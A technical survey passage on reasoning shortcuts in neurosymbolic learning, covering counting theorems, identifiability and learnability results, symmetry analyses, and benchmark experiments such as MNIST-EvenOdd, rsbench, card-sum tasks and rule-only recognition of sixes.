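The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit that brings the sum to 9, which gives ten possibilities. It can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as it reads the 2 as the digit that brings the sum to 5, which gives six. The two choices are independent, so 60 readings fit the training set, and 59 of them are wrong.

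A million more images of the same two sums would rule out none of the 60 readings, but adding examples of 5 + 5 = 10 would leave only six, because the network would have to read the 5 correctly and therefore the 4 as well. Adding examples of 5 + 3 = 8 too would leave only the correct reading.

### Counting the maps that keep every label right

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a theorem. They set the pixels aside and describe a network by a map α, which takes the true concept vector g of an input to the concept vector that the network outputs. For a network with perfect concepts, α leaves every vector unchanged. Let β(c) be the label that the rules give to concept vector c. A map is a *deterministic* reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one vector and still satisfies β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. "Deterministic" means that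 the network settles on one output for each g instead of spreading its probability over several. The number of such shortcuts is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

The sum runs over every map the network can learn. Each map contributes 1 if it meets the condition in braces and 0 otherwise, and the subtraction removes the correct map from the count. If the result is above zero, perfect label accuracy does not guarantee correct concepts.

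The standard worked example is XOR, here with two images that each show a 0 or a 1.

| True digits | Label | Outputs that keep the label right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

A network that looks at both images together could learn any of 4⁴ = 256 maps. Two outputs give the right label in each row of the table, so 2⁴ = 16 maps get every label right, and 15 of these are shortcuts. One shortcut always outputs 0 for the first digit and the label for the second. This is concept collapse, where several true concept vectors share one learned vector. Another shortcut swaps 0 and 1 in both digits.

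If the same network reads each digit without seeing the other, the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to one. Such a network can only read both digits correctly, read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two fail because they give every pair the label 0. The swap is the one remaining shortcut, and no XOR label can rule it out, because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout never changes whether two digits differ.

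Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a closed formula for the number of label-preserving maps when the training data cover every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map. The number is the product of n_y^(n_y) over all labels y, where n_y is the number of concept vectors that lead to label y. For XOR this is 2² × 2² = 16. In the dashcam example, one combination of "red light" and "pedestrian" leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. The shortcuts include reporting every pedestrian as a red light and swapping the two concepts.

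For the standard task of adding two digits from 0 to 9, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps when the network reads both images together. If the same network reads each image separately and the training set covers all pairs, only the correct map remains, so there are no shortcuts. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 correctly, and 0 + 7 = 7 then forces it to read 7 correctly. The same argument applies to every other digit.

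These counts are the same for all four families of models, because each agrees with ordinary logic when the concepts are certain.

### When more data cannot help, and when a count of zero is enough

The theorem rests on three assumptions, which the overview by Marconato and colleagues states explicitly:

- The label depends on the input only through its true concepts.
- Every input has one definite true concept vector.
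- The rules give every concept vector exactly one label.

Digit addition satisfies all three. Street scenes do so only roughly, because a blurred figure at the kerb may or may not count as a pedestrian. The results on perfect models also assume noise-free labels and unlimited data. These assumptions favour the model, so the negative results are hard to blame on poor data.

The main negative result is *non-identifiability*, meaning that the labels do not determine the concepts. A model reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when its label probabilities match the true ones on all inputs, apart from a set with probability zero. Suppose the rules give the same label to two different concept vectors, and one of them occurs in the data. A network that predicts every concept correctly can then be changed to output the other vector wherever it used to output the one that occurs. The changed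 network predicts the same labels, so its likelihood is just as high, but it gets those concepts wrong. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two networks, because they predict the same labels on all of it.

Most useful rules give the same label to many concept vectors, because they reduce many situations to a few decisions. But the argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to make the change. A network that reads digits one at a time, for example, cannot read 4 + 5 as 3 + 6 without also misreading 4 and 5 in every other sum that contains them.

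So far each network has assigned a single reading, but a network can also spread probability over several, for example by giving two readings a probability of one half each. For DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optima. So if the correct map is the only deterministic optimum, it is the only optimum.

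Other rule layers need an extra condition, which Bortolotti and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the name *extremality*. It prevents a model from reaching full confidence in a label by mixing concept vectors that lead to different labels. The most probable label under a mixture of two such vectors must have a lower probability than the most probable label under at least one of them alone. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If it divides its probability equally between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), the sums 1 and 2 each get a probability of one half, while either pair alone would make its sum certain. Logic Tensor Networks meet the condition with suitable versions of "and" and "or".

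If extremality and the three assumptions hold and there are no deterministic shortcuts, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the correct concepts. This is the strongest positive guarantee for fixed rules, but it doesn't hold if even one shortcut remains. In the XOR task with separate reading, the only remaining shortcut gets every digit wrong.

### What sets the count

A designer can change four parts of the counting formula: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the set of maps the network can learn. The next table shows changes to one part at a time.

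| What changes | Maps that fit before | Maps that fit after |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: from "A or B" to "2A + B", for two yes-or-no concepts | 27 | 1 |
| Training data: 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 join the two original sums | 60 | 1 |
| Objective: the concepts must also allow the input to be reconstructed, for the parity of three bits | 65,536 | 576 |
| Network: it reads each XOR digit separately | 16 | 2 |

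The rule 2A + B gives each of the four combinations of A and B its own label, from 0 to 3, so a correct label is consistent with only one combination. The rule "A or B" is the dashcam rule with different variable names.

Adding a second task on the same concepts also makes the rules stricter. The overview suggests training on both the sum and the product of the digits. For the two original pairs, four readings fit both tasks, not just the correct one as the overview states. Swapping the 4 and the 5 changes neither the sum 9 nor the product 20, and swapping the 2 and the 3 changes neither the sum 5 nor the product 6.

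Gaps in the training data matter most for a network that can learn any map. If the XOR training set never contains the pair (1, 1), the network can output any of the four vectors for it, and the number of maps that fit rises from 16 to 32. Half of these maps would also give the wrong label for (1, 1), but training would not reveal the error.

A reconstruction term in the objective rules out collapse, because the model cannot redraw two different inputs from the same concept vector, but it still allows swaps. In the formula by Marconato and colleagues, the term changes each factor n_y^(n_y) to n_y!, the number of ways to rearrange n_y items. With three bits and a label that indicates whether the number of ones is odd, four vectors lead to each label, so the number of maps falls from 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. When they trained a small DeepProbLog model on this task, it learned a wrong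 map both with and without the reconstruction term. Annotating some combinations directly also reduces the number of maps, but slowly at first. One fully annotated combination for each label would still leave 4,096 of the 65,536.

### Few label errors, many concept errors

Counting maps applies only to models that get every label right. Real models make some mistakes, so researchers have separately used statistical learning theory to study whether a small label error guarantees a small concept error.

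*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares two losses. The label loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and the concept loss is the same quantity for the true concept vector, each averaged over the data. The *shortcut risk* is the concept loss minus the label loss. In the dashcam frame, where the model gives probability 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian", the label "stop" has a loss of 0.08. If the frame really shows a red light and no pedestrian, the true vector has probability 0.72, so the concept loss is 0.33 and the difference is 0.25. If it shows a pedestrian and no red light, the true vector has probability 0.02 and the difference is 3.83. Training uses only the label loss, so it treats the two cases the same.

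They also measure how much the labels reveal about the concepts, using *knowledge complexity*, the average number of concept vectors that a label rules out. In the dashcam example, "go" rules out three of the four vectors and "stop" rules out one. If the four kinds of frame are equally common, the average is 1.5. The highest possible value is 3, one less than the number of vectors, and it occurs only if every label leaves only one vector possible.

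Their central theorem applies whenever knowledge complexity is below this maximum and the network can learn any mapping. Under these conditions, some networks have zero label loss and arbitrarily large concept loss. The result agrees with non-identifiability, but a network can have infinite concept loss even if it misreads only one kind of frame, because assigning zero probability to the true vector for that kind is enough. A dashcam network with zero label loss still has to read every "go" frame correctly, since only one vector leads to "go".

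To obtain an upper limit, Yang and colleagues restrict the network. One restriction is that no concept vector may be more than η times as probable as any other. With C vectors and knowledge complexity D, the expected shortcut risk is then at most

½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C

Stricter rules raise D and lower the limit. A finite training set adds further terms, one of which shrinks as 1/√N for N examples, but the three terms above remain however large N is. For small tasks, the limit is almost uninformative. With four vectors and η = 10, the true vector always has a probability of at least 1/31, so the concept loss cannot exceed 3.43 under any rules. The formula gives a limit of 3.45 for the dashcam example. The limit becomes informative when there are many vectors and each label rules out nearly all of them.

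Yang and colleagues also prove that abductive learning has a lower shortcut risk than the methods that sum over all compatible concepts, but this is partly because of how they define the risk. For abductive learning, they subtract its own training loss, which depends on the probability of the one explanation it selects. That loss is never smaller than the label loss of the same network, which depends on the total probability of all compatible explanations. A network with the same wrong concepts can therefore have a lower shortcut risk under abductive learning simply because they subtract more. Their more substantial result bounds the risk by the error rate of the distance function, which abductive learning uses to choose among explanations. If this function usually picks the true explanation, the network learns good concepts, but someone has to find such a function for each task.

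A more encouraging theorem, by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), covers inputs made up of k separate units, such as k images of digits, all read by the same network. Marconato and colleagues explain its main condition, *k-unambiguity*, in their overview. When all k units have the same concept value, the rules must give a different label if every unit is switched to any other single value. Addition meets this condition because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but XOR does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label.

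If a model makes no label errors, this condition guarantees that its concepts are right. For example, a network that read every 3 as a 4 would mislabel the pair (3, 3). For imperfect models, the theorem shows that the concept error is at most of order e^(1/k) as the label error e approaches zero. If the rules fail the condition, the label error can be zero even though the network gets every concept wrong, as in the XOR swap.

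The number of training examples that suffices for this guarantee grows as 1/ε^k, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the concept error. Halving the error therefore multiplies that number by about four with two digits per sum (k = 2) and by about sixteen with four (k = 4). The training data also have to contain pairs that repeat a digit, like (3, 3). Although addition is unambiguous in every case, 60 readings of the digits fit if the data contain only the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2. No one has yet extended the bound to networks that process all the units together.

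### Shortcuts as a puzzle with several solutions

The two sums can also be written as a constraint satisfaction problem, a puzzle with one unknown for each of the four digits in the images: V₄ + V₅ = 9 and V₃ + V₂ = 5. In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025), He and Li derive such a problem from any task of this kind. They group the inputs that the network treats alike, make each group an unknown, and turn every training example into a constraint. They prove that a model can learn the correct concepts from labels if and only if the problem has exactly one solution. If it has several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ. For example, adding 5 + 5 = 10 to the two sums leaves six solutions, which have the same values for the 4 and the 5 and differ only on the 2 and the 3.

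In a 2026 conference paper, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino looked for properties of the rules that guarantee a single solution. One candidate is *discrimination*, which means that swapping two concept values always breaks a constraint. A rule set with only one solution must have this property, since a swap that broke no constraint would produce a second solution. Discrimination might also seem sufficient, because familiar reasoning shortcuts are often swaps, such as 0 with 1.

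The converse is false. Their counterexample has three images with the intended values 0, 1 and 2. The two rules require the second and third values to each be one more than the value before, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Three readings satisfy both rules.

| | First image | Second image | Third image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 0 | 1 |

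Swapping any two values in any of these rows breaks a rule. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in the intended reading gives 1, 0, 2, and 0 does not follow 1. The shortcuts rotate all three values at once, so a designer who checked every pair of concepts for confusion would miss them. The rules link all three images, directly or through the middle one, so linking every concept to the others does not rule out shortcuts either. Takemura and colleagues leave open which simple properties of the rules would rule them out.

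Their main analysis considers only one-to-one readings, in which no two digits share a value, but a real network can give two digits the same value. One of their test tasks uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It has no one-to-one shortcuts, but it has two in which different digits share a value.

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
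| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both satisfy all four sums. A certificate that a task has no one-to-one shortcuts is therefore weaker than a certificate that it has none.

Takemura and colleagues also established how hard it is, in general, to check whether a task has shortcuts. A single wrong reading that fits the rules proves that it does, and such a reading can be verified quickly. Proving that no such reading exists is harder. They show how to convert any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one-to-one to the ways of making the formula true, so the task has no shortcuts exactly when the formula can never be true.

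Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*, so a method that did this efficiently for every task would prove that P = NP. Counting the shortcuts is *#P-complete*, as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. These results describe the worst case, but software can check many small tasks for shortcuts in under a second.

### Which shortcuts are the same mistake

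The rotation in the counterexample is a symmetry of the rules because it turns every valid reading into another valid reading. Takemura and colleagues use such symmetries to group shortcuts. If a symmetry turns one shortcut into another, the two are in effect the same mistake, and a single piece of information may remove the whole group. In the counterexample, knowing the true value of one image determines the values of the other two.

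Their definition applies the same relabelling to every output of the network. That makes sense if all the outputs are digits, but not if one is a colour and another a shape. In August, Xu (2026) pointed out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that the definition as stated fits none of the four benchmarks with mixed concepts on which Takemura and colleagues had tested their software.

One of these benchmarks, CLE4EVR, shows two computer-generated objects. By default, the rule is that they must match in colour, shape and material. Two colours, three shapes and two materials give 12 ways to satisfy the rule, and a network could output any of them for matching objects and still get the label right. Xu tried the most direct way of applying the shared definition, numbering the values of each attribute and looking for a relabelling of the numbers that works for all attributes together.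 Apart from leaving everything unchanged, only one such relabelling exists. It groups the 12 solutions into six pairs, so it accounts for six of the 66 possible pairs and leaves the other 60 (90.91%) unexplained.

This figure is misleading. The relabelling swaps red with blue, rubber with metal, and two of the three shapes. Which shape it leaves unchanged depends on the order of the shapes in the configuration file. Xu corrects this by letting each output have its own relabelling. The rule then has 24 symmetries, which connect all 12 solutions, and the unexplained share falls to 0%. The correction concerns applying Takemura and colleagues' symmetry definition to concepts of different kinds. Xu does not dispute the shortcut counts they published.

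For yes-or-no concepts, Xu gives an exact test. Symmetries of this type account for every alternative if and only if the set of solutions is an *affine coset*. This means that combining any three solutions bit by bit, writing 1 where an odd number of them have a 1 and 0 elsewhere, always gives a solution. The XOR solutions for the label 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1), pass the test, and flipping both bits turns one into the other. The dashcam solutions for "stop", (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), fail it because they combine to (0, 0), which means "go".

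Xu's symmetries only relabel the values within each concept, so they don't include the best-known reasoning shortcut, which exchanges pedestrians and red lights. That exchange preserves the dashcam rule but moves values from one concept to another. If symmetries fail to explain a shortcut, that is therefore not evidence that the shortcut is unusual or more serious.

### Which solution training will pick

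The theorems do not fully cover trained models. The results on perfect models do not apply to a network whose likelihood is slightly below the maximum. The statistical bounds do apply to it, but only on data like the training data, and the network can still assign the wrong concepts to combinations that were not in training. Marconato and colleagues say that combining the two approaches in one theory is an open problem. The counts also depend on which maps a network can learn, and nobody knows that set exactly for a real network of any size.

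The largest gap is that a list of solutions does not show which one training will reach. Fifteen of the 16 maps for XOR are wrong, but that does not mean training goes wrong 15 times in 16. The overview argues that training has no reason to favour one map over another. This is true as far as the labels go, since every map on the list fits them equally well, but gradient descent may well favour some maps anyway, as it favours easy features in ordinary networks.

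A network's design alone can force it to choose between equally likely concepts. If the XOR label is 1 and nothing else is known, the digits are equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the network should give each pair a probability of 50%. Most neurosymbolic models cannot represent this distribution because they treat the concepts as independent. If such a model gives each digit an even chance of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of 25%, and the correct label gets only 50%. The model can increase the likelihood by settling on one pair. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes this as committing to a single option "with no evidence to prefer it".

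Xu's experiments suggest that training can favor some of the possible shortcuts over others. Xu trained standard models on arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten times for each task, and looked for examples in which the answer was right but the digits were wrong. All 94 such examples involved multiplication by zero. Twelve other answers also allowed alternative readings that the network could have produced, but none led to a shortcut. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead.

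A network that reads 0 × 7 as 0 × 9 still gets the right product, so misreadings that leave the answer correct would be concentrated in multiplications by zero even if the models had learned no wrong concepts. Xu estimated that independent misreadings, at the rates the models made them, would produce 6.2 such errors per training run. The observed average was 9.4. Imperfect digit recognition is therefore enough to explain about two thirds of these errors, and only the remaining third suggests that training on labels pushed the models towards mistakes that the labels could not reveal.

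## Controlled experiments with fixed rules

To find out which reading a network learns, researchers have trained models on small tasks that provably permit shortcuts. One can list the possible readings of such a task by hand, which helps in interpreting a low concept score. A model with a reasoning shortcut gives the right labels, so its concepts must match a reading on the list. If they match none, the model has not learned the task. Researchers have published tables containing both kinds of failure and sometimes call both shortcuts.

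### Complete data, wrong concepts

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues first tested two tasks whose training sets cover every combination of concepts. In the first task, the network computes the parity of three bits, which it receives directly, not as images. In the second, it computes the sum of two MNIST digits. For each task, they trained models with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks from different starting weights, collected 30 models per method with a likelihood of at least 0.95, and counted how many had learned a reasoning shortcut.

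| Model | Parity, bits read together | Sum, digits read together | Either task, read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The training results match the counts at both extremes. A vast number of maps fit when the network processes the whole input together, and only the correct one fits when it processes each bit or digit separately. (Swapping 0 and 1 fits two-bit XOR but not three-bit XOR, where it changes the parity.) However, about one in six Semantic Loss models avoided the shortcuts in digit addition, which would be practically impossible if training were equally likely to produce any map that fits.

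### Sums of even digits and sums of odd digits

Reading digits separately is no longer enough once most of the pairs are missing. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training set has only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, and no pair combines an even digit with an odd one. Leaving aside the order of the digits, the sums are:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

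If the network reads the 4 as some digit t, it must read 6 as 10 − t, 8 as 12 − t, 0 as t − 4 and 2 as t − 2 to get the sums right. These are all digits only if t is between 4 and 9, so there are six possible readings of the even digits. Its reading of the 9 determines its readings of the other odd digits in the same way, again with six possibilities. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 combined readings that fit the sums, 35 of which are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give the number as 7 × 7, but their equations allow only six readings for the even digits and six for the odd. A wrong t makes all five even digits wrong, so a model that fits the sums has either all or none of the even digits right, and the same holds for the odd digits.

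The next table gives each model's average F1 scores over ten runs. A digit's F1 score is high only if the model recognises most images of that digit and rarely mistakes other digits for it.

| Model | Label F1 | Digit F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |

DeepProbLog's label score shows that it had not fully learned the task, but the other two models got nearly all the labels right and almost none of the digits. If each of the 36 readings had been equally likely to be learned, a sixth of the digits would have been right on average.

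Training may favour readings that use few digits. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits, and just two of the 36 readings do that. This is one of them:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A network with this reading adds all 16 training pairs correctly. Of the other 84 pairs, it would get eight right (0 + 8, 2 + 6, 1 + 7 and 3 + 5, in either order). It would get every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong. An ordinary test set would not reveal these errors because it is drawn from the same 16 pairs as the training data.

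A smaller task, MNIST-AddMul, supports the same conclusion. The network sees only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The correct reading fits their sums, but so does a second one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, and so uses three different digits instead of four. After training on the sums, all three models had a digit score of 0.0%, although an even choice between the two readings would have led about half the runs to the correct one. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also had label scores of only about two thirds, because they failed on the digit 3 altogether. Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the products, and when Marconato and colleagues trained the models on both together, the digit scores rose to between 98.3% and 99.8%.

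### A benchmark suite with harder inputs

All these tasks use handwritten digits or bare bits. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight tasks with a wider range of inputs. It also includes countrss, a program that counts a task's shortcuts before training.

| Task | Input | What the model must work out |
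|---|---|---|
| MNMath | handwritten digits | the results of a system of equations |
| MNAdd-Half | two digits from 0 to 4 | their sum, after training on a few pairs |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | two even or two odd digits | their sum |
| MNLogic | handwritten 0s and 1s | whether they satisfy a random logical formula |
| Kand-Logic | pictures of coloured shapes | whether the pictures follow the same pattern |
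| CLE4EVR | computer-generated objects | whether objects match in properties such as colour and shape |
| BDD-OIA | real dashcam images | which driving actions are safe |
| SDD-OIA | computer-generated traffic scenes | which driving actions are safe |

They trained five models on three of the tasks. The first two were DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The third was a *concept bottleneck model*, which also predicts named concepts but learns the step from concepts to label instead of receiving rules. It needs some concept labels, so they gave it a few. The last two were an ordinary neural network and one built on CLIP, a large pretrained model for images and text. Neither has named concepts, so the researchers extracted concepts from their internal activity after training, and this extraction adds noise. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1, with the label score first and the concept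 score second.

| Model | MNAdd-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the tasks induced shortcuts in all the models. The clearest support is DeepProbLog's result on the even and odd digits, where it got nearly all the labels right but almost all the digits wrong. Many of the other label scores are too low to firmly diagnose a reasoning shortcut, since a model using one still gets the labels right. On Kand-Logic, which has three shapes and three colours, most of the models had concept scores no better than the roughly one third expected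 from random guessing. The concept bottleneck model had labels for four of the ten digits, and its digit score of 0.44 is close to what it would get from those four alone.

The suite also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that a model never outputs. On the even and odd digits, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.70, equivalent to using three of the ten digits, which matches the earlier experiment. Low collapse does not mean that the concepts are right. On Kand-Logic, the same method had no collapse, but its concept score was 0.35.

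For SDD-OIA, the researchers ran an out-of-distribution test modelled on the ambulance example, with the same concepts but new rules for emergencies. The label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Wrong concepts would be expected to cause such drops, though the models also made many mistakes under the original rules. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts but fell from 0.60 to 0.45, while CLIP had the worst and fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, so the test does not rank models by the quality of their concepts. A network without rules to swap faces a different problem when the task changes, so its drop does not measure its concepts in the same way.

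### Playing cards that are worth the same

A cleaner experiment would change only the rules, and Rader and Russo (2026) came close to this in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*. NeurASP combines a neural network with answer set programming, a logic language whose solver can list every combination of concepts that fits a label. Training raises the total probability of the listed combinations, as the Semantic Loss does. Rader and Russo made the method fast enough for photographs of playing cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards.

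The input is two, three or four cards, and the label is the sum of their values. In *Card sum*, a card's value is its rank, from 2 to 14, plus 0, 13, 26 or 39 depending on the suit, so every card has its own value. In *Card prodsum*, the value is the rank multiplied by 1, 2, 3 or 4, again depending on the suit. The 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth 6, so swapping one for the other never changes the sum. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, first for labels and then for cards.

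| Number of cards | Card sum | Card prodsum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% / 98% | 98% / 67% |
| 3 | 83% / 94% | 90% / 66% |
| 4 | 60% / 86% | 74% / 58% |

With two cards, changing the values left label accuracy unchanged but lowered card accuracy by 31 percentage points. In Card sum, label accuracy is lower than card accuracy because a single misread card makes the total wrong. Three cards read independently with 94% accuracy would all be right 83% of the time, which matches the label accuracy. In Card prodsum, label accuracy is higher than card accuracy. If every card error led to a wrong sum, a card accuracy of 67% would leave only about 45% of the two-card labels right.

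All five two-card runs of Card prodsum converged to the same label accuracy but different card accuracies. Rader and Russo found that each run assigned the ambiguous cards differently and merged a different number of them. The 52 cards have only 34 different values, and 21 cards have a value that no other card shares. A network that assigns every card the right value could therefore have a card accuracy anywhere from 40% (21 of 52) to 100%. If it picked at random among the cards with the right value, it would average 65% (34 of 52), with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The measured average was 67%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. It seems that the models learned almost everything about the cards that can be learned from the sums, and that chance determined the rest.

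The four-card results are harder to interpret. Each label fits tens of thousands of combinations on average, and label accuracy is only 60% even in Card sum, which has no shortcuts of this kind. Rader and Russo suggest that training gets stuck in poor solutions because it can reduce the loss on an example by matching any of the listed combinations.

### Sixes without labels

In the card task, the rules require the model to use its concepts. A model can instead satisfy an "if A then B" rule vacuously, by predicting that A is false. Li and colleagues, who first described this problem, tested for it with their digit classifier. The classifier sees no labelled 6 and has only the rule that if the rotated image is a 9, the upright image is a 6.

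The rule's escape clause is that the rotated image is not a 9. Sixes make up only about a tenth of the test images, so overall accuracy hardly shows whether a model relies on this clause. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often the escape clause was true and how often the model recognised the 6 on the test images of sixes. Takemura and Inoue repeated the test in July 2026 with a different selection of methods. A dash in the table means the method was not part of that experiment.

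| Method | Original test: escape clause true | Original test: 6 recognised | 2026 test: escape clause true | 2026 test: 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 27.4% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 0% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 49.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | – | – | 99.6% | 7.8% |
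| NeurASP | – | – | 98.8% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | – | – | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | – | – | 77.7% | 92.3% |

In the 2026 test, DeepProbLog reached 87.2% overall accuracy even though it never recognised a 6. The network trained with the Semantic Loss satisfied the escape clause every time and also recognised no 6s. Its overall accuracy was 76.1%, against 88.4% for the network without the rule. That network recognised no 6s either, so the rule must have reduced accuracy on the other digits.

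The method that Li and colleagues proposed gives each way of satisfying a rule its own cost and adds the costs with adjustable weights. For this rule the total is

τ · (cost of the escape clause) + (1 − τ) · (cost of "the image is a 6")

where training adjusts τ between 0 and 1. Other methods multiply the two parts, so progress on the escape clause weakens the signal about sixes. In a weighted sum, that signal lasts until its weight reaches zero. In their own test, the method raised overall accuracy to 98.8%. It failed completely in the 2026 test, although Takemura and Inoue used the published code. They don't explain the discrepancy. Their training runs were short, with 10,000 examples and five passes through the data, and a method that has to learn its weights as it goes may need longer. Marconato and colleagues raise a different objection: this approach spreads probability over every combination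 of concepts that satisfies the rules, including the unintended ones, so it does not address reasoning shortcuts directly.

### How the matrix method works

Takemura and Inoue write the rules as a matrix Q, with one row for each rule and one column for each statement and each negated statement. The vector w contains the network's truth values for all of these. The method computes

h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w))))

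The inner part adds up how far each condition of a rule falls short of being true. The matrix D then passes the result to the rule's conclusion. To forbid a combination, the method makes it imply an extra statement z, which training pushes towards false. In the test with sixes, z is true if the rotated image is a 9 and the upright image is not a 6.

Let a be the network's probability that the rotated image is a 9, and b its probability that the upright image is a 6. When z is 0, the formula reduces to max(0, a − b). The usual probabilistic formula for the same violation is a(1 − b).

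| For a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 | a(1 − b) | max(0, a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the violation | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gain from lowering a | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gain from raising b | 0.3 | 1 |

As described earlier, the product rewards raising b less as a shrinks. In the matrix method, raising b helps exactly as much as lowering a until b reaches a. This fits the result that the model learned to recognise sixes and classified fewer rotated sixes as nines than the network without the rule.

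Takemura and Inoue offer a different explanation, that their encoding forces each statement close to true or false, so the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. The formula does not support this, because it counts the rule as fully satisfied whenever b is at least as large as a, for example when both are 0.05. They also credit the one-to-one link between network outputs and logical statements, but acknowledge that NeurASP has such a link and still recognised no sixes. The equal incentives are a more plausible cause, though no experiment has isolated them. They do not help on every task. On ordinary digit addition, the matrix method reached 88.5% digit accuracy, compared with 91.7% for a version based on multiplication.

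In this test too, another method did better than the matrix method. DeepStochLog, which is related to DeepProbLog and based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7% of the sixes. When Takemura and Inoue withheld the labels for 9 instead, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the nines and the matrix method 65.6%, while every other method that used the rule recognised none. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised only 42.4% of the sixes.

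The test was also easier to pass because Takemura and Inoue applied the rule only to unlabelled images of sixes, so moving a prediction towards "6" was always correct. With a mixture of unlabelled digits, a method would also have to learn when not to answer "6".

### Low scores that are not shortcuts

The same paper's second experiment uses MNIST-Half, the task with the digits 0 to 4 whose two shortcuts Takemura, Inoue and Nishino listed. The task's sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Takemura and Inoue then added 0 + 2 = 2, and later 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table shows digit accuracy.

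| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | All seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 21.1% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
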